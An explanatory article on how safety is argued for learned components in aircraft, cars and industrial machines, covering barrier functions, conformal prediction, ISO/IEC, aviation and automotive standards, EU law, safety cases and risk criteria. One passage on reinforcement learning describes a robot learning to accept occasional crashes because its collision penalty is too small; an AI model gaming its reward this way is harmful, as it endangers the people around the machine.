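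Suppose a jet is 300 metres above its minimum altitude and descending at 100 metres per second. If the backup can accelerate the jet upwards at 20 metres per second squared, the jet will lose another 250 metres before it levels out, which leaves a margin of 50 metres.

The safeguard then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

*u* = (1 − λ) × *u*(pilot) + λ × *u*(backup).

Far from the limit, λ is 0 and the pilot notices nothing. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1 and the backup takes over smoothly. This avoids the sudden handover of the Simplex switch and lets the pilot fly close to the limit.

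Singletary and colleagues tested the method on the X-62 with a human pilot who tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The safeguard kept the aircraft within those limits in all 14 tests. Fourteen successes rule out only failure rates above about 19%, but the argument for the method is mainly mathematical.

That mathematics guarantees that the margin stays positive in a model of the aircraft. For the guarantee to hold for the real jet, the equations must describe how it responds to its controls, the sensors must measure its position and speed correctly, and the backup region must be safe. If the jet in the example carries more weight than the model assumes and can accelerate upwards at only 15 metres per second squared, it loses 333 metres of altitude and breaks the limit by 33 metres, while the calculation still gives a margin of 50 metres.

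Engineers can test how much such differences matter. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a safeguard that was designed with a simple aircraft model and then tested in a more detailed simulation of the X-62, built from flight data, with a neural network controlling the aircraft and another aircraft ahead. The designers could also subtract a reserve from every margin to cover known errors in the model, though this would tighten the envelope.

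A barrier function does not detect obstacles either. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports successful flight tests of a camera-only collision safeguard that uses barrier functions, with aircraft approaching each other at up to 144 kilometres per hour. If the vision system does not detect the other aircraft, the safeguard calculates its margin as if that aircraft were not there.

### Margins with a known error rate

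Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error rate to a network's predictions without analysing the network. It suits safeguards that have to rely on learned perception.

Suppose a robot arm works beside a person, and a network predicts where the person's hand will be in half a second. Engineers record 9,999 predictions and measure how far each was from the true position. The largest error is 40 centimetres, so they program the arm to stay more than 40 centimetres away from the predicted position. If the next prediction comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 10,000. The hand can be outside the margin only if that error is the largest, and the chance of that is one in 10,000.

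This holds for any network, and a bad one gets a margin so wide that the arm can hardly move. But the engineers need at least 1/α − 1 recorded examples for an error rate of α, and the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples they might have recorded. A particular set may contain no large errors and produce a margin that is too narrow. To be 95% confident in the margin they have, the engineers need about 3/α examples, the same number as for a test without a failure.

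| Permitted error rate | Fewest examples for the average guarantee | Examples for 95% confidence in one margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 999,999,999 | 3 billion |

The guarantee assumes that past and future examples are interchangeable. Ten thousand images from one worker's shift do not meet that condition for a different worker, and the old margin may be too small if the factory speeds up its line. The error rate is also an average over situations. If one prediction in 100 is made while a person is stumbling, all the errors could occur in those predictions. With an overall error rate of one in 10,000, the hand would then be outside the margin in one stumble out of 100, when avoiding it matters most. Engineers can calibrate stumbles separately, but they then need 9,999 recorded stumbles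 for the same error rate.

The error rate is also per prediction, so a robot that makes ten predictions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong still makes 3.6 errors an hour. Most do no harm, because the arm is usually nowhere near the hand. If the engineers could not rely on that and wanted no more than one error in a million hours, they would need about 36 billion examples.

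## What do regulators and standards bodies ask for when no failure probability can be shown?

A company that makes robot arms cannot record 36 billion predictions of where a hand will be before it sells its first arm, but it still has to satisfy the law and the standards its customers use. Standards bodies have mostly responded by restricting what a learned component may do, and by asking for a disciplined development process and a written argument that the machine is safe enough.

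### Sorting AI by what it can affect

For industrial machines, the usual starting point is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems. It notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The report sets no requirements, but it suggests sorting each use of AI on two scales.

One scale, the usage level, describes how the AI can affect a safety function, such as stopping a metal press when somebody's hand is under it.

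| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A network detects the hand and stops the press |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network reports that a safety sensor is getting dirty |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A model writes the program that stops the press |
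| B2 | Helps with development, but the function makes no automatic decisions | A model writes the program that reports dirty sensors |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network sets the pace of work, so the safety system has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts when the press needs oil |

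The other scale, the technology class, describes whether engineers have methods for assessing the AI. Class I covers AI that they can develop and review under existing safety standards. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but extra requirements and tests can make up for this. For class III, ISO/IEC states that when it published the document, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. For example, the mathematical libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

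Engineers may use class III technology only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function and existing standards suffice. Level D is also the only level at which a network may keep learning during use.

ISO/IEC does not classify the three machines below. The placements are judgements based on its definitions, and another engineer might reasonably disagree with them.

| Machine | Usage level | Technology class |
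|---|---|---|
| A learned controller sets a motor's speed, and a conventional limiter cuts the power above a fixed speed | C | II if it has a few inputs that engineers can test across their whole range, otherwise III |
| A learned vision monitor stops a robot arm when a person comes near | A1 | II in a fenced cell with fixed lighting, III in a public place |
| A language-model agent requests valve positions, and a conventional interlock blocks dangerous ones | C, or D with strict separation | III |

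The agent's class can matter even when it has an interlock. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. An agent can do this, for instance by letting the pressure in a tank rise too high every day, and ISO/IEC knows of no adequate methods for class III at level C. The designer could argue for level D by choosing an interlock built for continuous demands and ensuring that the agent can't change its settings. Such an interlock costs more than one designed for a single demand a year, but engineers can assess it entirely under existing standards.

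The scheme has drawn criticism since it was a draft. Steimers and Bömer, of a German institute for occupational safety, object in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the usage levels do not reflect how dangerous the machine is. A network that stops a press and one that stops a slow conveyor belt both belong to level A1. They also object that the classes depend on compliance with safety standards, although the document that defines them was written because those standards do not address AI. Both features remain in the published version.

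In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) argues that the scheme describes AI in a way that does not fit learned control. In the wording Ladkin quotes, an algorithm uses a model to produce something like a prediction. In NASA's experiments with an MD-11 airliner, a network translated the pilots' ordinary commands into engine thrust so that they could fly without the usual control surfaces. The network produced commands, and its next input depended on how those commands affected the aeroplane. The edition that India's standards body adopted describes a model and its parameters, which suits a learned controller better. However, ISO/IEC notes that its diagram of an AI system leaves out feedback loops, so the part of Ladkin's objection that concerns feedback still stands.

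### A successor in draft

A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is turning this advice into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the website of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. Engineers are meant to use the specification alongside existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 and its bands of failure probability.

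The specification was still a draft in mid-2026. The comment period on a draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* from Serbia's standards institute (ISS). At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore based a webinar on a draft and warned that the content might change.

Kindermann (2025), who runs functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, thinks AI developers tend to feed data into a system and are satisfied if it behaves well. According to *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, the group wanted to ask developers how they manage requirements and versions, and for solid proof that the concept is valid. Kindermann adds that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify that choice after an accident, though engineers may one day have to justify leaving it out.

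### Aviation keeps learned components away from catastrophe

Aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for a neural network's weights. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a document that would fill this gap, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

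A 2025 presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the document's publication date. A first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The draft limits the risk mainly by limiting its scope. It covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and the network must stop learning before it enters service. Reinforcement learning, which trains many robot controllers by reward, is left for a later issue. Makers also cannot use the document for a component that needs a development level above C. In aviation, level C normally goes with major failure conditions, which are allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3/*p* rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support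 that figure. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would accumulate those hours in one year. The same fleet would need 10,000 years to support the catastrophic threshold.

A learned component could still be part of a more critical system. Existing aviation practice allows one component to have a lower development level if an independent component, developed to the highest level, also prevents the catastrophe. The learned component is then like the complex controller in a Simplex design, and the strictest evidence has to come from the independent component.

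The draft treats the hardware that runs a network like any other hardware with random failures, but its approach to the network itself is less settled. SAE International and EUROCAE state that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also state that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted errors. A network that misses one image in 1,000 is hard to call correct in the ordinary sense. The two statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the network's measured error rate meets its requirement, and somebody then has to derive that requirement from how safe the aeroplane must be.

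The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes this link in its guidance on machine learning. The maker's safety assessment determines how well the model must perform, and the maker then has to bound how much worse the model could do on new data than it did in tests. With *n* independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(20) / (2*n*)).

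For a million images, the last term adds a margin of about 0.0012. A network that gets 1% of them wrong therefore has a true error rate below about 1.12%, provided the test images represent the operating conditions. This is precise enough to show that the network makes at most one error in 50 images, but the same test could not show a rate of one in a million, because the margin alone is 1,200 times that rate.

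Converting an hourly limit to a per-image limit can produce requirements of that kind. A landing system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If an error on a single image could cause a major failure condition, the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow an error on one image in 3.6 billion. The maker therefore has to combine many images, as Pai's detector for airport signs does, and show that the errors do not repeat from one image to the next.

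The difficulty extends beyond Europe. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Three standards for one car

Carmakers use three documents together to cover different sources of danger. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults in a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which are dangerous limits in what a system can sense or decide when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI systems and the models in them. A car's failure to brake for a pedestrian could fall under any of the three.

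| Why the car did not brake | Where engineers mainly deal with it |
|---|---|
| A memory bit flipped | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun dazzled the camera | ISO 21448 |
| The training images included nobody in a wheelchair | ISO/PAS 8800 |

Only ISO 26262 has the numerical targets for hardware, and those targets don't cover the other two rows. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers using ISO/PAS 8800 begin with a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI, then manage data and build the model. They derive the requirements from sources including the range of inputs the system will face, an analysis of its hazards, and any weaknesses that appear in operation. For the third row, a developer might require a minimum number of training images of wheelchair users and a separate test of how many the network misses.

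ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning as a whole but not the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, according to the scope reproduced in ISS's *ISO/PWI PAS 8800-2*. A proposal for a second part ended in March 2026 without leading to a project. In end-to-end driving systems, learned models do the whole job from sensor data to driving, so engineers have fewer separate parts to assess. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, consider it difficult to justify such a system by standards alone, because validated standards for such new technology are lacking.

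The United Nations rules that many countries use to approve vehicles take a different approach for automated lane keeping. UN Regulation No. 157 forbids the system to cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it defines some of those collisions by formula. If a slower car cuts in ahead, and its sideways movement was visible beforehand, the system must avoid hitting it whenever

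*t* > *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where *v* is the difference in speed in metres per second and *t* is the time to collision in seconds when the other car enters the lane. If *v* is 10 metres per second, *t* must be more than 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The system must avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but the formula does not require it to avoid one at 11 metres.

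In situations the regulation does not specify, the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. An examiner can test all this on a track without estimating a probability. But a few successful track tests cannot show how often the system would fail to notice the other car in rain or at dusk. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party approved in draft in January 2026, therefore also requires a safety case from makers and an audit of how they manage safety.

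### What European law requires of machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, lets the makers of most machines declare for themselves that a product complies. They must go to an independent assessment body if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned monitor that stops a robot arm and keeps learning in use would clearly fall under this rule. A learned motor controller behind a conventional limiter probably would not, since the limiter performs the safety function. It is less clear whether the rule covers a network that stopped learning before the maker sold it.

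The regulation also requires a form of containment. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space for movement. A maker can meet this requirement with fences, end stops and limiters, whatever the network does.

The EU AI Act also applies if the AI counts as high-risk. Makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, but the act sets no maximum failure rate. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on keeping autonomous systems compliant as they change, cites the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, as published in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026.

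### Arguing that a machine is safe enough

Chen and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The maker starts with a claim such as "the car brakes for pedestrians in time" and breaks it down until evidence can support each part. For example, service records might support the claim that the brakes work, and tests might support the claim that the network detects pedestrians early enough.

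AMLAS, a method from the University of York, sets out how to build the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum miss rate at 50 metres.
3. Specify what data the model needs, and show that the data meet the specification.
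4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers did not use for training.
6. Install it in the system and check that the assumptions from the earlier stages still hold.

These stages start with a set of examples that somebody has already collected. In reinforcement learning, the controller produces its own data by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, and a reward scores the results. A robot trained with too small a penalty for collisions may learn to accept an occasional crash to save time. AMLAS-RL, a 2025 extension, adapts the method to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The safety argument for such a vehicle has to cover the simulator and the reward as well as the finished controller.

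Chen and colleagues point out that the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce, that most of the work is manual, and that the method does not fully cover systems that learn or adapt during use. They also note that engineers sometimes write a safety case to document decisions they have already made.

Assurance 2.0, a newer framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to counter this by requiring engineers to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the pedestrian network might be that the test images contain nobody in a wheelchair. The maker must then collect such images or openly accept the remaining risk. Looking for defeaters is valuable because it targets design flaws that an average error rate hides, but it finds only the objections somebody thinks of.

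A safety case also doesn't remove the need to measure failure rates. If it claims that the network misses no more than one pedestrian in 10,000, the network still has to be tested on about 30,000 pedestrians. Doubts about individual claims also add up. If the argument depends on 20 claims, an assessor is 99% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. That level of confidence may be enough to approve a warehouse robot that moves at walking pace behind a conventional bumper switch, but it cannot support a claim about events that happen once in a billion hours.

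### How safe is safe enough?

ISO/IEC expects the acceptance criteria for an AI component to agree with a general criterion for tolerable risk, and it names four:

- ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the maker to go on reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
- MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", compares the risk with the death rate of the age group least likely to die. In its usual form, a new technical system may add at most one death per 100,000 people a year.
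- GAMAB, a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no more dangerous overall than the one it replaces.
- PRB, a "positive risk balance", requires the new system to prevent more harm than it causes, usually in comparison with human drivers.

The permitted risk depends heavily on the criterion. For someone who works beside a robot arm for 1,600 hours a year, MEM would limit the risk of death to about 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A driverless car that only matched the death rate of human driving in US traffic would have a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 40 times as high, and might still pass GAMAB.

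Comparing driverless cars with human drivers makes it possible to gather enough evidence, because a large fleet can drive the necessary distance within a few years. The comparison also reflects a real choice, because when a driverless car does not make a trip, a person usually drives instead.

The distance a car must drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver depends on which driver it is compared with. The UN regulation refers to a competent and careful driver, not an average one. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as average drivers, a developer needs twice the distance to show that a car matches them.

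An overall comparison can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and driverless cars would kill 40, but those 40 include ten wheelchair users instead of one. The driverless cars would pass GAMAB even though they are ten times as dangerous for wheelchair users. A comparison based on last year's crashes also can't reveal a flaw that the next update introduces across the whole fleet.

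### Numbers, rigour or a human baseline

Standards bodies and safety engineers disagree about what should replace a proven failure probability. Some want to keep numerical targets for learned components but set them at levels that tests can confirm. A car standard that China initiated in 2026 takes this approach. Chinese and US experts jointly lead the project, according to *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (Wang, 2026). Li Bo, a researcher at China's institute for car standards, describes a limit of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving. Engineers would divide this limit among the AI subsystems in different driving situations.

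That limit is 10,000 times as high as the ISO 26262 target for grade D hardware. It is also close to the rate at which human drivers have injury crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, about one in 10,600 hours at 25 miles per hour. If every failure injured somebody, a car that just met the limit would be no safer than a human driver, so the standard will have to define which failures count. But a developer could test the limit, because 100 cars driving day and night could complete 30,000 hours without a failure in less than two weeks.

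Dividing the limit among subsystems is valid if any one subsystem's failure counts as a failure of the car. Ten subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours cannot together exceed the limit, even if their failures are correlated, because correlation can only make the failures coincide. Correlation becomes a problem if engineers loosen the limit for two networks because they assume the second will catch the first one's mistakes.

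Others would rely on hazard analysis and disciplined development. Khlaaf argues for this approach for AI, and Daniels and Tudor for software in general, mainly because an error rate does not tell engineers which flaw to correct. They also fear that such a number gives false assurance. Ladkin notes that statistical evaluation of safety-related software remains controversial. The planned aviation standard and TS 22440 both emphasize the development process, although the aviation draft also includes performance thresholds.

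Disciplined development earned its reputation in aviation with programs whose code engineers could read and trace to requirements. The weakness of this position is that nobody has yet shown that well-managed data and careful training produce neural networks with similarly few dangerous mistakes. Finding out requires counting the mistakes of networks developed this way, so the position still depends on statistics.

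Accepting the human baseline avoids both problems, because the machine then only has to do less harm than the people it replaces. This baseline is most convincing for cars, where human performance is poor and well documented. It suits aviation less well, because the accident record there reflects pilots working with certified systems, and a learned component would have to match that combination.

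In a factory there may be no human to compare with. If a learned vision monitor replaces the light curtain that stops a press, the curtain is the existing system to compare it with. Suppose the curtain meets SIL 3, which allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. To show that the monitor is at least as good, its maker would need 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or almost three and a half years on 1,000 presses running day and night.
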